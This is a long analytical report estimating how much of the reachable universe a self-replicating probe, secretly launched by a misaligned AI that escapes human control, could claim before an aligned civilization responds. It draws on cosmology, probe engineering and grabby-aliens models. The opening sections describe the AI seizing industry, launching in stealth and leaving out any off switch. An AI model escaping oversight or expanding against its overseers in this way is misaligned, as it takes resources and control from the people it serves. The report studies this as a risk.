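# How much of the reachable universe one rogue interstellar launch would forfeit

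## The claim that one launch is a point of no return

A self-replicating probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that would travel to another star, mine whatever material it found there, and build copies of itself and the industry to launch them. The copies would travel to further stars and do the same. Writers often call it a von Neumann probe, after John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked out in the 1940s how a machine could in principle reproduce.

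The idea entered astronomy through an argument about aliens. The astrophysicist Michael Hart asked how long one civilization would need to spread through the whole galaxy. At a tenth of the speed of light, it would need 650,000 years, or at most two million if the travellers paused at each star to found a colony, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). The physicist Frank Tipler then replaced the colonists with von Neumann's machines. Centauri Dreams' *interstellar probes moving beyond bracewell* (2026) retells his argument that a single civilization that decided to send probes would be enough, and that the probes should have reached every star by now. Such a small start is enough because the probes copy themselves. If their number doubles with each generation, one probe becomes a hundred billion, roughly the number of stars in the Milky Way, in 37 generations.

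The same property makes a single escape alarming. An advanced AI with the wrong goals might get one probe out of the solar system before anyone could stop it. After that, it can seem only a matter of time before the AI spreads through the rest of the galaxy and much of what lies beyond, which makes the launch look like a point of no return.

### The scenario

Suppose that a misaligned AI gains control of enough industry to build one self-replicating probe and launches it (the "rogue launch"). The AI then loses at home, perhaps because people shut it down or because it never controlled more than a small part of the solar system. A civilization with values we would endorse (the "aligned civilization") continues on Earth. It has capable AI systems and a solar system's worth of matter and sunlight to build with, and it can launch probes too. The "rogue lineage" is everything that descends from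 the escaped probe, including every copy and every copy's factories.

A misaligned AI here means one that pursues goals we would not endorse, even if it hates no one. Training might have taught it to care only about a high reading on some internal counter, or it might want to fill space with a slightly mistaken version of happiness. The scenario requires only that the AI uses the matter it controls for its own goals instead of ours, and that its copies inherit those goals.

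Such an AI also wouldn't need an unusual motive to leave. Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* reports an argument by the astrophysicist Sergey Popov that a rational AI would treat expansion as risk management, since one accident can destroy anything that lives in only one place. Energy would hardly stop it. The same article estimates that sending off a 10-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light takes about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, which a one-gigawatt power station delivers in half a day. At half the speed of light, the probe would need about 3,000 times as much energy, before any allowance for braking. That is a little over four years of the same station's output, which is still small for anyone with large-scale industry in space.

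The scenario assumes that the probe works, and it might not. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, objects that discussions of these machines give a single sentence to what is probably the hardest step, mining local material and building a copy. Digging up an asteroid is easier than concentrating the useful elements out of mixed rubble with no gravity, water or atmosphere to help, and Marinko ranks even that as the easiest of four problems. This seems a good reason to doubt that anyone will launch a working probe soon, but it is less reassuring about an AI capable enough to design one. If replication is too hard for the rogue lineage, it may well also be too hard for the aligned civilization's probes, and then neither side will fill the reachable universe (all the matter that something leaving the solar system now could ever arrive at, given the speed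 of light and the accelerating expansion of space). Marinko's doubts do support some hope that a probe built in haste, by an AI about to lose, would fail where a carefully tested one would succeed.

A rogue launch changes the outcome only if humanity keeps Earth. If the AI takes Earth as well, no aligned civilization is left to launch anything, and the AI gets the whole reachable universe whether or not a probe left early. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that in essentially all worlds where AI disempowers humanity, AI still spreads to other stars, even though the human species survives in most of them.

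### Why nobody can call the probe back

The launch is irreversible, but the speed of light is not the reason, because a radio message travels faster than any spacecraft and would eventually overtake the probe. If the probe moves at half the speed of light, a message sent one year after launch takes another year to catch up. If the probe moves at 99% of the speed of light, the same message takes 99 years.

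A message that reaches the probe may not stop it, because the probe runs software that its maker chose. A maker who wanted the lineage to survive would leave out the off switch and any receiver that could trigger it. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* argues for solving the off-switch problem before anyone builds such machines. Its warning example is "grey goo", the engineer K. Eric Drexler's 1986 thought experiment about tiny replicators that escape from a laboratory and multiply without limit. Solving the off-switch problem first is sensible advice for people building their own probes, but it doesn't help against a builder who does not want the probes to stop. In an earlier paper that Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* discusses, Carl Sagan and William Newman warned that self-replicating probes, even those of careful builders,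 would endanger their makers and spread unchecked.

The remaining option is to stop the probe by force. A faster craft could in principle catch it, or reach its destination first and wait there. Either plan requires the pursuer to know where the probe is going, and neither is a recall in any ordinary sense. Once the probe has arrived and copied itself, stopping it becomes much harder, because whatever worked on one machine would have to work on all of them.

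### What "point of no return" could mean

The phrase runs together three claims:

1. Nobody can undo the launch.
2. The rogue lineage takes some territory permanently.
3. The rogue lineage takes most of the future.

It is easy to slide from the top of this list to the bottom, and each step down needs an argument of its own.

A launch that nobody can undo may still forfeit none of the reachable universe. The rogue probe could hit a grain of dust on the way, fail to extract metal from rock at its destination, or find an aligned probe already at work there. Suppose the rogue probe leaves at half the speed of light for a star ten light-years away, a trip of 20 years. An aligned probe that leaves five years later at 80% of the speed of light would arrive 17.5 years after the rogue launch and have two and a half years to prepare for the rogue probe's arrival.

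A permanent loss of territory can also fall far short of losing most of the future. Suppose the probe arrives first and nobody ever dislodges the rogue lineage from its first star. Anders Sandberg's *Space races* (2018), a study of competitive space settlement from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, puts the number of targets in the reachable universe at around 10²². If the aligned civilization confined the lineage to that one star, the loss would be only one part in 10²². If the aligned civilization instead waited ten billion years while the lineage spread at full speed, the loss would be close to total. Neither extreme is likely, but some territory is gone forever in both, so knowing that a loss is permanent reveals little about its size.

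A useful measure is the rogue share, the fraction of the resources otherwise available to the aligned civilization that the rogue lineage claims first and keeps. A star that the lineage reaches first but later loses does not count. Galaxies that the expansion of space carries out of reach before anyone arrives don't count either, since everybody loses those. The claim that the lineage takes most of the future means that the rogue share exceeds one half, and people who talk of total ruin must mean that it is close to one.

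Tipler's argument does not show that one launch is a point of no return. Centauri Dreams reports that he thought a wave of replicating probes would be unstoppable, but his argument concerns a galaxy in which nobody is trying to stop it. He does not consider a second expansion that leaves the same star a few years later with better equipment. A lineage of probes that would fill an empty galaxy might get half of a contested one, or only a small part, and his argument can't be used to determine which.

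### The answers on offer

Few people have addressed the question directly. Those who have come near it disagree about as much as it is possible to disagree.

The novelist Charles Stross holds that one probe is enough to ruin a galaxy. He imagines it being released by alien "griefers" (a gamer's word for players who enjoy spoiling the game for others). The Week's *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick* outlines the scenario. The probe seeks out a system with plenty of planetary mass and takes the planets apart to build a Matrioshka brain, a network of enough solar-powered computers to capture all the star's light. The brain then searches nearby stars for oxygen, artificial radio signals and other signs of life. In a passage quoted on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, it finally builds "N-D lasers", beam weapons that draw on the output of a whole star, and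 fires on any planet that shows signs of technology. The galaxy then stays empty of interplanetary civilizations until the stars go out. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* applies the idea to a galaxy with many settled systems, where a release by any one of them threatens all the others.

In this scenario, lasers do the damage and self-replication spreads them. A probe that built factories but left its neighbours alone would take territory without ending a civilization. The pessimistic answer therefore depends on attack beating defence across interstellar distances, which Stone expects. Even so, Stone gives self-replicating machines only a 75% chance of being able to end a galactic civilization. Stone also doubts that the launch of an early, slow human mission to another star would be the real point of no return, because better ships that left years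 later could catch up with it.

Hanson objects to Stross on different grounds: he doubts that griefers would stay griefers. Some would be tempted to switch to rapid growth inside a region they seemed to control, and once that had succeeded often enough, the others would have little chance of stopping them. This is a decent reason to doubt that griefers explain why we see no aliens. It doesn't make a rogue launch less worrying, because a rogue lineage that switched from sniping to growth would still be rogue.

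In 2024, a commenter in a forum thread under the quick takes of the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman gave a milder answer. The commenter wrote that the prize is "continuous rather than discrete", so whoever launches late still gets some of the cosmos, but thought a latecomer would "lose out big time" because probes multiply exponentially. The commenter quoted an example from the researcher Carl Shulman. In his example, robotic machinery that doubles twelve times in a year grows 4,096-fold, so a rival one year behind may find the first mover's robots on the Moon and all the asteroids.

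The first half of this seems right, but the second half seems shaky. Machinery inside one solar system can double like that for a while because raw material is always nearby. Between stars, travel time limits growth. A year's head start puts the edge of an expansion at most one light-year further out, however fast the factories behind it double. Shulman's example is more relevant to who ends up controlling the solar system, and in this scenario that is already the aligned civilization.

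Sandberg finds that when two groups start from the same place at the same time and each can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources can send a faster probe to every target and pre-empt its rival completely. Applied directly to the rogue launch, this would be the most hopeful of these results, because the aligned civilization has most of a solar system to use and the AI had only what it could seize. But the rogue launch comes first, and very likely in secret, which breaks two of the conditions. Sandberg himself remarks that stealthy early launching may be desirable for the weaker side.

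### What the answer turns on

Much of this disagreement comes from what each writer holds fixed. The rogue share depends mostly on five quantities, and it can range from almost nothing to almost everything as they vary.

If the aligned civilization can build faster probes than the one that escaped, it can make up for a late start over a long enough distance. But if both sides already travel at the highest practical speed that energy, braking, dust and radiation allow, the later probe can never catch up on a straight run to the same target.

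The response delay, D, is the number of years between the rogue launch and the aligned civilization's own launches. A ten-year delay is negligible compared with the 650,000 years or more in Hart's calculation, but long compared with the time a fast probe needs to reach the nearest stars. The aligned civilization could therefore lose its whole neighbourhood but very little of the universe. It could lose far more if holding the neighbourhood lets the rogue lineage obstruct expansion beyond it.

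The build time, τ, is the time between a probe's arrival and its first onward launches. Sandberg cites an earlier estimate of about 40 years for putting a new system's resources to use. A long build time slows the rogue lineage at every stop, and at the first stop it also gives a pursuer τ more years to arrive.

How soon the aligned civilization responds depends on whether it sees the launch. If telescopes detect the launch, the civilization knows that it is in a race and roughly where the probe is headed. If the launch goes undetected, there may be no response, only the expansion the civilization was already planning, on whatever timetable its politics produced.

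The last factor is whether first claims hold. Sandberg assumes they do, because an owner who can convert matter into energy can burn its resources rather than surrender them, leaving an invader who wants them with a net loss. This reason does not apply to Stross's griefers, who do not want resources, or to attacks with a beam weapon, which need not capture anything. Under defence-dominant conditions, where holding territory requires far fewer resources than seizing it, the order of arrival permanently determines the rogue share. Otherwise that share can change, and a lineage that began with one star could end with all of them or none.

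## How large the reachable universe is, and how speed and delay shrink it

The rogue share is a fraction of what the aligned civilization could have claimed if no probe had escaped. That total is finite, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Even a civilization that left today at the speed of light and met no rivals would reach only a small part of the galaxies that astronomers can see.

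### Why there is a limit to travel

Cosmologists describe the growth of space with the scale factor, a(t), which is the size of space at time t relative to its size today. It equals 1 now and will equal 2 when the distance between any two widely separated galaxies has doubled. Gravity holds stars, galaxies and clusters of galaxies together, so only the gaps between clusters grow.

Dividing an ordinary distance by the scale factor gives the comoving distance. Two galaxies that drift apart with the expansion keep the same comoving distance forever, so comoving distance works like a fixed map on which to mark a traveller's progress. Light covers one light-year every year, but when the scale factor is 2, that light-year is only half a light-year on the map. The total map distance open to light that leaves today is therefore

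r = c ∫ dt / a(t), with t running from today to the infinite future,

where c is the speed of light.

Whether this total is finite depends on how the scale factor grows. In a universe that contained only matter, expansion would keep slowing down. Light's yearly progress on the map would shrink so gradually that the total would have no limit, and a light beam would eventually pass every galaxy. In the standard cosmological model (ΛCDM), a constant dark energy fills space and makes the expansion accelerate until distances double every 12 billion years. Light's yearly progress on the map then halves every 12 billion years. If that growth rate already held today, light would cover about 8.7 billion light-years on the map in the first 12 billion years, half as much in the next 12 billion, and so on. The total would never exceed 17.3 billion light-years.

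In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) computes the integral using the measured expansion and gets 16.5 billion light-years. This is a little below 17.3 billion because distances currently grow by a larger percentage each year than they eventually will. Ord estimates that a sphere of this radius holds about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. That is less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe, whose radius is 46.4 billion light-years. Some of the reachable galaxies are already receding from us faster than light, but a light beam can still catch them because the expansion of space also carries the beam along.

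### How firm the figure is

Newer measurements hardly move the radius. Substituting x = 1/a, and ignoring a tiny contribution from radiation, turns the integral into

r = (c/H₀) ∫ dx / √(Ωx³ + 1 − Ω), with x running from 0 to 1,

where H₀ is today's expansion rate and Ω is the share of matter in today's energy density. Ord uses 0.308 for Ω and 14.4 billion light-years for c/H₀. Recent survey data in *Dark Energy Survey* (2026) give an Ω of 0.3025 and an H₀ of 68.30 kilometres per second per million parsecs (a parsec is 3.26 light-years). With these values the radius comes to about 16.4 billion light-years, a figure calculated here and not a published one.

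A larger doubt is whether dark energy stays constant. Physicists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is exactly −1 if dark energy never changes. Ord explains that the limit on travel still applies for any fixed w between −1 and −1/3, but not above −1/3. If w is below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

In 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies, produced evidence that w changes with time. *DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) combined its data with supernovae and the afterglow of the Big Bang. The combined data favored changing dark energy at 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which of three supernova samples was included. Particle physicists usually want five before they announce a discovery. Other teams have since corrected all three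 samples, and the figures now lie between 3.2 and 3.4, according to *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026). That paper's own merged sample of 2,884 supernovae gives 3.3, though a Bayesian comparison of the same models finds only a weak preference for changing dark energy. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) finds no significant preference in DESI's data alone.

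This is suggestive but far from settled, and the limit on travel depends heavily on it. In the formula that Camilleri and colleagues fit, w rises as space grows. If that formula kept holding, the acceleration would end in roughly ten billion years, when distances have grown by about 80%, and nothing would limit travel after that. This extrapolation is also calculated here, and it deserves little trust, because the formula is a convenient fit to the past and not a theory of what dark energy will do. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) mentions the remote possibility that expansion will reverse and the universe collapse, which would end travel. The next large test comes in June 2027, when the Euclid space telescope's team will release the data needed for cosmology, according to *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)* (Aussel, 2026). Until then, 16.5 billion light-years is a reasonable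 working figure for the limit, provided that dark energy stays constant.

### How reach depends on speed

A spacecraft travelling at a constant fraction f of light speed can reach f times as far as light can, so the volume within its reach is proportional to f³. Ord points out that a top speed of 10% of light speed leaves only a thousandth of the matter within reach.

A craft must accelerate repeatedly to keep a constant speed, because expansion reduces the momentum of everything that moves through space. If it coasts, it gradually slows down relative to the galaxies it passes. Sandberg reports calculations by Stuart Armstrong showing that a craft that leaves at half the speed of light reaches 1.24 billion parsecs if it coasts, and 2.31 billion if it stops every billion years and accelerates again.

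| Way of travelling | Reach (billion parsecs) | Reach (billion light-years) | Share of the maximum volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half light speed, one launch | 1.24 | 4.0 | 1.8% |
| Half light speed, new launch every billion years | 2.31 | 7.5 | 11.8% |
| Half light speed, continual re-acceleration | 2.36 | 7.7 | 12.6% |
| 80% of light speed, one launch | 2.34 | 7.6 | 12% |
| 80% of light speed, continual re-acceleration | 3.77 | 12.3 | 51% |
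| Light speed | 4.71 | 15.4 | 100% |

The parsec figures for half light speed and for light are Sandberg's. The rows for 80% of light speed combine the f rule with Sandberg's finding that re-acceleration adds 61% to the reach at that speed. The last column, calculated for this report, is the cube of the ratio of each reach to the reach of light. Sandberg's limit for light is a little below Ord's, but elsewhere in the study Sandberg rounds it to 5 billion parsecs (16.3 billion light-years), close to Ord's figure.

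Self-replicating probes belong in the rows with repeated launches, because a lineage that builds new industry at each stop launches again from each one. Sandberg suggests that stops might be about 100 million parsecs apart, the typical size of the voids between galaxies. At half the speed of light, a probe crosses that distance in about 650 million years, so a new launch every billion years looks easy.

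If the speed ceiling (the highest practical speed for any probe) were half the speed of light, about 87% of the light-speed volume would be out of everyone's reach, so a rogue launch could not forfeit it. When everyone shares a ceiling, the right baseline is the volume that probes could reach at that speed. At half light speed, that volume contains about 2.5 billion galaxies.

The speed of the escaped probe itself matters much less. The first probe is limited to what its maker could seize, but its descendants would have whole star systems to build with and could launch faster probes. A lineage that kept to 1% of light speed forever would be confined to roughly a millionth of the maximum volume.

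### What waiting costs when nobody else is launching

Every year of waiting moves the edge of the reachable universe inward by about one light-year. Ord estimates that three galaxies become unreachable each year, which is about one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume. Waiting a million years would lose 0.02% of that volume, about 50 million years would lose 1%, a billion years around 20%, and ten billion years around 80%. About 150 billion years from now, a traveller could no longer leave the Local Group, the 55 galaxies, including ours, that are bound together by gravity.

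Waiting a century puts about 300 galaxies out of reach, or one in 50 million of those reachable. This fraction is nearly the same at any speed above 2% of light speed, because slower travel reduces the number of reachable galaxies and the number lost by nearly the same proportion. At half the speed of light, a century's delay loses about 40 galaxies.

Losing three hundred galaxies to a century's delay is a large loss, but almost anything useful that a civilization did with the century would make up for it. For example, a fleet that left a hundred years late would reach as far as one that left today at half the speed of light if better engines made it about 0.9 metres per second faster, which is less than walking pace. (This figure too is calculated here, from the rule that reach equals speed times the distance still open to light.) Ord similarly argues that a year's delay is worthwhile if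 it raises the chance of reaching the launch date by one part in 5 billion.

*Universal Limits on Computation* notes that in an accelerating universe, a civilization that starts collecting energy later can reach less of it. Stars also burn fuel during the delay, but Ord estimates that they radiate less than 0.1% of their mass over their whole lives. A civilization that could use the rest, for instance by dropping matter into black holes, would therefore lose little energy to a century of starlight.

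These estimates of the loss from delay assume that no one else is trying to reach the galaxies first. A civilization alone in the universe could spend a thousand years deciding what to do with it and lose one part in 5 million of what it could reach. If a rogue lineage is already on its way, it can claim galaxies still well inside the reachable universe during the wait, so the estimate of three galaxies a year no longer holds.

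### Most of the resources are far away

Since volume grows as the cube of distance, most of a sphere's contents are near its surface. Half of the reachable universe lies more than 13 billion light-years away, in the outermost fifth of the radius. Only an eighth lies within half the radius.

Losses close to home would be a tiny share of the reachable universe. Losing the whole Milky Way would forfeit one galaxy in 20 billion. If the rogue lineage took everything within 300 million light-years, a region Ord compares to our supercluster, Laniakea, the loss would be about six parts in a million. Losing everything within a billion light-years would forfeit 0.02%. If travel is limited to half the speed of light, these shares are eight times as large, but the largest is still below 0.2%.

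Travellers would reach most of these places only in the far future. According to Ord, travellers at a constant speed reach half of their reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 90% within 60 billion. To take a noticeable share of the total, a rogue lineage would have to keep arriving first across billions of light-years. Beating the aligned civilization to only the nearest hundred stars, or even the nearest hundred galaxies, would fall far short.

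This claim is about quantity, but nearby space might be worth far more than its volume suggests if people want to live there, or if holding it gives an advantage in competing for the rest of the reachable universe.

### Other civilizations may claim some of it first

So far we have assumed that the universe is empty apart from us and whatever we launch. If other civilizations are expanding too, they would have taken some of those 20 billion galaxies anyway, so a rogue launch could forfeit less.

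Physicist S. Jay Olson's *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) models expanding civilizations like steam bubbles in boiling water, which appear at random places and grow until they merge. The civilizations appear at random in a universe that is roughly uniform on large scales, and each spreads outward as a sphere. If they appear independently, the chance that a given place is still unclaimed is e⁻ᴺ, where N is the average number of civilizations that would have had time to reach it. About 37% of space is still unclaimed at N = 1, but only 5% at N = 3, so a universe can go from mostly unclaimed to mostly claimed fairly quickly.

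The rate at which such civilizations appear is unknown, and the best evidence about it is that nobody has taken over the Milky Way. In a later paper, Olson (2015) used this fact to estimate the rate in 81 scenarios, which differ in how atypical humanity can be. In nearly all the plausible ones, the nearest visible galaxy-spanning civilization is at a cosmological distance. The estimate assumes that some civilizations that fill a galaxy go on to others and that our position is not too unusual. Nobody can check either assumption at present.

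Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model is simpler and its conclusions are bolder. Hanson has since acknowledged, in Overcoming Bias' *Hail S. Jay Olson*, that Olson got to the basic approach first. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, define a grabby civilization as one that expands at a speed common to all of them, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts until another displaces it. The model has three parameters:

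- The growth in the birth rate over time comes from the number of very unlikely "hard steps" between dead matter and advanced life. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all by time t grows as tⁿ. Estimates from the timing of major events in Earth's history put n at roughly 3 to 9, and Hanson and colleagues allow for 3 to 12 when they apply the rule to large volumes of space instead of single planets.
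- The overall birth rate comes from treating humanity's date as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations arise.
- The speed comes from the empty sky. Slow expanders would look large to us long before they arrived, whereas very fast ones would arrive soon after their light did.

Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Their main argument for the model is that humanity seems to have appeared strangely early. The hard-steps calculation implies that over 99% of advanced life would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and planets stay habitable for less than 50 billion years. Grabby aliens would explain our early arrival because they fill space,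 which sets a deadline for other civilizations to appear.

The inference about speed looks weaker than the rest. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) challenges the assumption that expanders are easy to see, and without that assumption we can infer much less from an empty-looking sky. Ord describes how a patient civilization could deliberately hide by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until light from that activity could no longer warn others. Hanson and colleagues accept that aliens might be subtle and slower than estimated, and they suggest looking for long circular arcs in the sky that would mark the borders of alien territory.

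The argument from earliness is also open to dispute, because our early arrival is less puzzling if planets around small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable. Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection assumes advanced life must follow a path like Earth's. That seems fair, but one planet's history is weak evidence for a number as precise as n. Marinko's doubts about self-replication apply to every model of this kind, including David Kipping's 2026 version, described in Centauri Dreams. If those doubts are right, however, there is no rogue lineage either.

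Sandberg asks how far away a traveller should aim if rivals exist. If expanding civilizations have an average density λ, they are typically about λ^(−1/3) apart, and Sandberg advises concentrating on targets at around that distance. Nearer targets are few, and more distant ones will probably be claimed by the time a probe arrives. One expanding civilization per million galaxies, for example, would put the distance at about a billion light-years. If λ is so low that this distance exceeds the limit set by the expansion of the universe, rivals can be ignored. Sandberg introduces λ as a rate per volume of spacetime but then uses it as a density in space, so the formula is only a rough guide. It also depends on civilizations keeping what they claim, and the value of λ is unknown.

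If the aligned civilization could expect only 100,000 to 30 million galaxies, the range Hanson and colleagues estimate, then even without a rogue launch its baseline would be between 700 and 200,000 times smaller than Ord's 20 billion. So 20 billion is best read as an upper limit. Galaxies beyond the alien frontier would not count as forfeited, regardless of how one values the aliens' use of them.

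A smaller baseline also makes early losses a larger share of the total. At the density of galaxies that Ord uses, 100,000 of them fill a sphere about 300 million light-years in radius (this and the next two figures are calculated here). If the aligned civilization and its alien neighbours all expand at close to light speed, a century's delay moves the eventual border inward by about 50 light-years. The civilization then loses one part in 2 million of its domain, compared with one part in 50 million in an empty universe. If a rogue lineage permanently took everything within 100 million light-years of Earth, the civilization would lose about 4% of its domain, compared with two parts in 10 million in an empty universe.

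## How one arrival becomes an expansion across galaxies

A rogue lineage can take a noticeable share of the reachable universe only if it grows from one machine at one star into fleets that leave for other galaxies. The machine must survive the trip, slow down, find usable material, build industry, copy itself and launch the copies. Several researchers have worked through these steps theoretically, usually assuming a civilization that has plenty of time and no enemies.

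### From a landed machine to the power of a star

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works out how humanity could send probes from the solar system to every galaxy in range. It distinguishes the replicator, the part that copies itself, from the probe, which also includes the engine and fuel for braking. Its upper limit for the replicator's mass is 500 tonnes, a figure from a 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas. According to Centauri Dreams' *Probing the Galaxy* (2022), Freitas put a self-replicating factory, of a kind a NASA study had proposed for the Moon, on a starship that could brake at its target. Copying would take 500 years in this design, mostly because the machine would gather fuel slowly.

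Armstrong and Sandberg's main case is a 30-gram replicator. They point out that the smallest acorns weigh about a gram and grow into large, solar-powered oaks that produce more acorns, and that a few grams could hold all the data for the replicator's AI and blueprints. But an acorn grows with soil, air and water, none of which an asteroid offers, so 30 grams looks optimistic.

The replicator's mass matters because braking multiplies it. A launcher at home can supply the speed, but the probe must carry whatever stops it. To shed a speed v and deliver a mass m₁, a rocket has to start braking with a mass of

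m₀ = m₁ exp[(c/w) artanh(v/c)],

where w is the speed of the engine's exhaust and artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, grows without limit as v approaches the speed of light. With a nuclear fission engine, a 30-gram replicator arriving at half the speed of light needs a 31-tonne rocket. At 80% of light speed it needs 32 million tonnes, and at 99% it needs more than the mass of Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore pair each speed with an engine that can handle it:

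| Braking engine | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Galaxies in range | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

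The launch time is how long the Sun takes to supply the whole fleet's energy, if collectors turn a third of its light into power and the launchers lose half of that power. The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's 20 billion because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies and assume the probes coast without stopping.

To capture the Sun's light, machines would take Mercury apart and turn half of it into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that surrounds a star. They would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The machines would use a tenth of the captured energy to launch rock into space, and turning the rock into working collectors would take five years. On these assumptions, each square kilometre of collectors would launch enough material in five years to make nearly 700 more (a figure calculated for this report), so about six rounds would use up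 the planet. In Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation, taking Mercury apart lasts 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass is removed in the last four years.

Sandberg's later build time of about 40 years comes from this. The paper itself has no 40-year figure, so the extra nine years or so presumably cover the growth from a landed machine to the first square kilometre of panels. If those panels weigh as much per square metre as the later collectors, a 30-gram replicator would, by this report's calculation, have to double its mass 27 times in nine years, or about once every four months. Nobody knows whether that is realistic. The mathematician Martin Barlow allows 1,000 years between arrival and relaunch. The build time could plausibly be anywhere from a few decades to a millennium.

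The six hours in the title therefore apply to a lineage that controls a star, not to an AI in a corner of the solar system. Even with a star that has 1% of the Sun's output, the launch would take only 25 days. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right about the engineering, a rogue probe could have descendants on their way to hundreds of millions of galaxies within about half a century of reaching its first star. Dust inside the Milky Way might force those probes to start from a few staging points outside it, which would add little time on this scale. A probe that reached another galaxy would build its own swarm and send probes to nearly every star there, so two or three generations would be enough to reach everything.

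Armstrong and Sandberg also expect that criminal or oppressed groups might flee at speeds nobody could match. They say the escaped probes would probably not fill much of the universe, although a dominant group might fill it by trying to get everywhere first. They offer no calculation for this. Their view of escaped probes seems right for fugitives who only want to hide, but a misaligned AI that wanted resources would have no reason to stop at one hiding place.

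### Why travel usually sets the pace

*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2020) points out that going from one settled system to 100 billion takes only about 36 doublings. The lineage could not keep doubling every 500 years, the copying time in Freitas's design, because it would then fill the Milky Way in about 18,000 years, and light needs about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Doubling has to slow once most stars near the older settlements are taken, since only settlements near the edge then have anywhere new to send a probe. From then on, the number of settled stars grows with the volume behind the settlement front, and the speed of the front matters more than the rate of copying.

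Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, gives a simple formula for that speed. If probes travel at speed v, cover a distance h per hop and need a build time τ at each stop, the front moves at

h / (τ + h/v).

Barlow assumes probes at 1% of the speed of light, hops of 100 light-years and a build time of 1,000 years. Each hop then takes 10,000 years of flight and 1,000 years of building, so the front moves at ten-elevenths of the probes' own speed and crosses the galaxy in about ten million years. The first row below is Barlow's case, and the others apply the same formula to different values:

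| Probe speed (share of light speed) | Distance per hop | Build time | Front speed as a share of probe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 light-years | 1,000 years | 91% |
| 10% | 100 light-years | 1,000 years | 50% |
| 50% | 100 light-years | 1,000 years | 17% |
| 50% | 100 light-years | 40 years | 83% |
| 50% | 10 light-years | 40 years | 33% |
| 50% | 326 million light-years | 1,000 years | over 99.999% |

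Building can therefore take up most of the time when fast probes make short hops, as they do around the first few stars. Between galaxies, with stops 326 million light-years (100 million parsecs) apart, even a thousand years of building is negligible compared with the travel time.

The front can stall if too few usable stars lie within a probe's range. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues find that the network of reachable stars stays connected when the average distance to the fourth-nearest usable star is within that range. At the density of stars near the Sun, this requires a range of about 7 light-years if every star is usable, 16 if one in ten is, and 34 if one in a hundred is (calculated here from their threshold). Machines that need only rock, metal and starlight could probably meet this condition easily, though a species looking for a second Earth might have trouble.

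A stalled front would eventually move again, because stars drift past one another and bring new targets into range. The fastest stars near the front move at roughly 100 kilometres per second and would carry settlements across the galaxy in about 300 million years, however poor the probes were. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues simulated boxes of 10,000 moving star systems and found front speeds close to those their formulas predict. Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) collects earlier studies of deliberate exploration, which estimate that filling the galaxy would take between 4 million and 300 million years.

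### Whether one probe is enough

Everything so far assumes that the first probe arrives in working order. A probe with a frontal area σ that travels a distance L sweeps out a volume σL. If each unit of volume contains ρ grains of dust large enough to destroy it, it will meet σLρ of them on average, and Sandberg gives its chance of meeting none as

exp(−σLρ).

If probes encounter an average of 0.1 fatal grains per trip, 90% survive. At an average of one, 37% survive, and at three, 5% do. Survival falls exponentially with distance, so the number of probes needed for one arrival grows exponentially.

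Armstrong and Sandberg imagine an unshielded probe that folds to a cross-section of one square centimetre and can withstand a blast like a grenade's. At 99% of the speed of light, hitting a grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram would destroy it, and about one probe in 31 would reach the most distant galaxies. They launch 40 at each galaxy and say this guarantees an arrival, but if the probes fail independently, the chance that at least one arrives is only 73%. Raising it to 99% takes about 140 probes (both figures calculated here). There is enough sunlight for the launch to more than triple the fleet.

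A mistake about the dust would be much worse. Armstrong and Sandberg regard the amount of intergalactic dust and the efficiency of the braking rockets as their weakest assumptions, and warn that ten times as much coarse dust would make it difficult to leave the Local Group. On a direct flight to the edge, only about one probe in 700 trillion would then survive. But this warning seems too strong for a lineage that stops to rebuild. Over 100 million parsecs, about 43% of probes would survive even with ten times the dust, and each stop could replace the losses. (These two figures are also calculated here, from their formula.)

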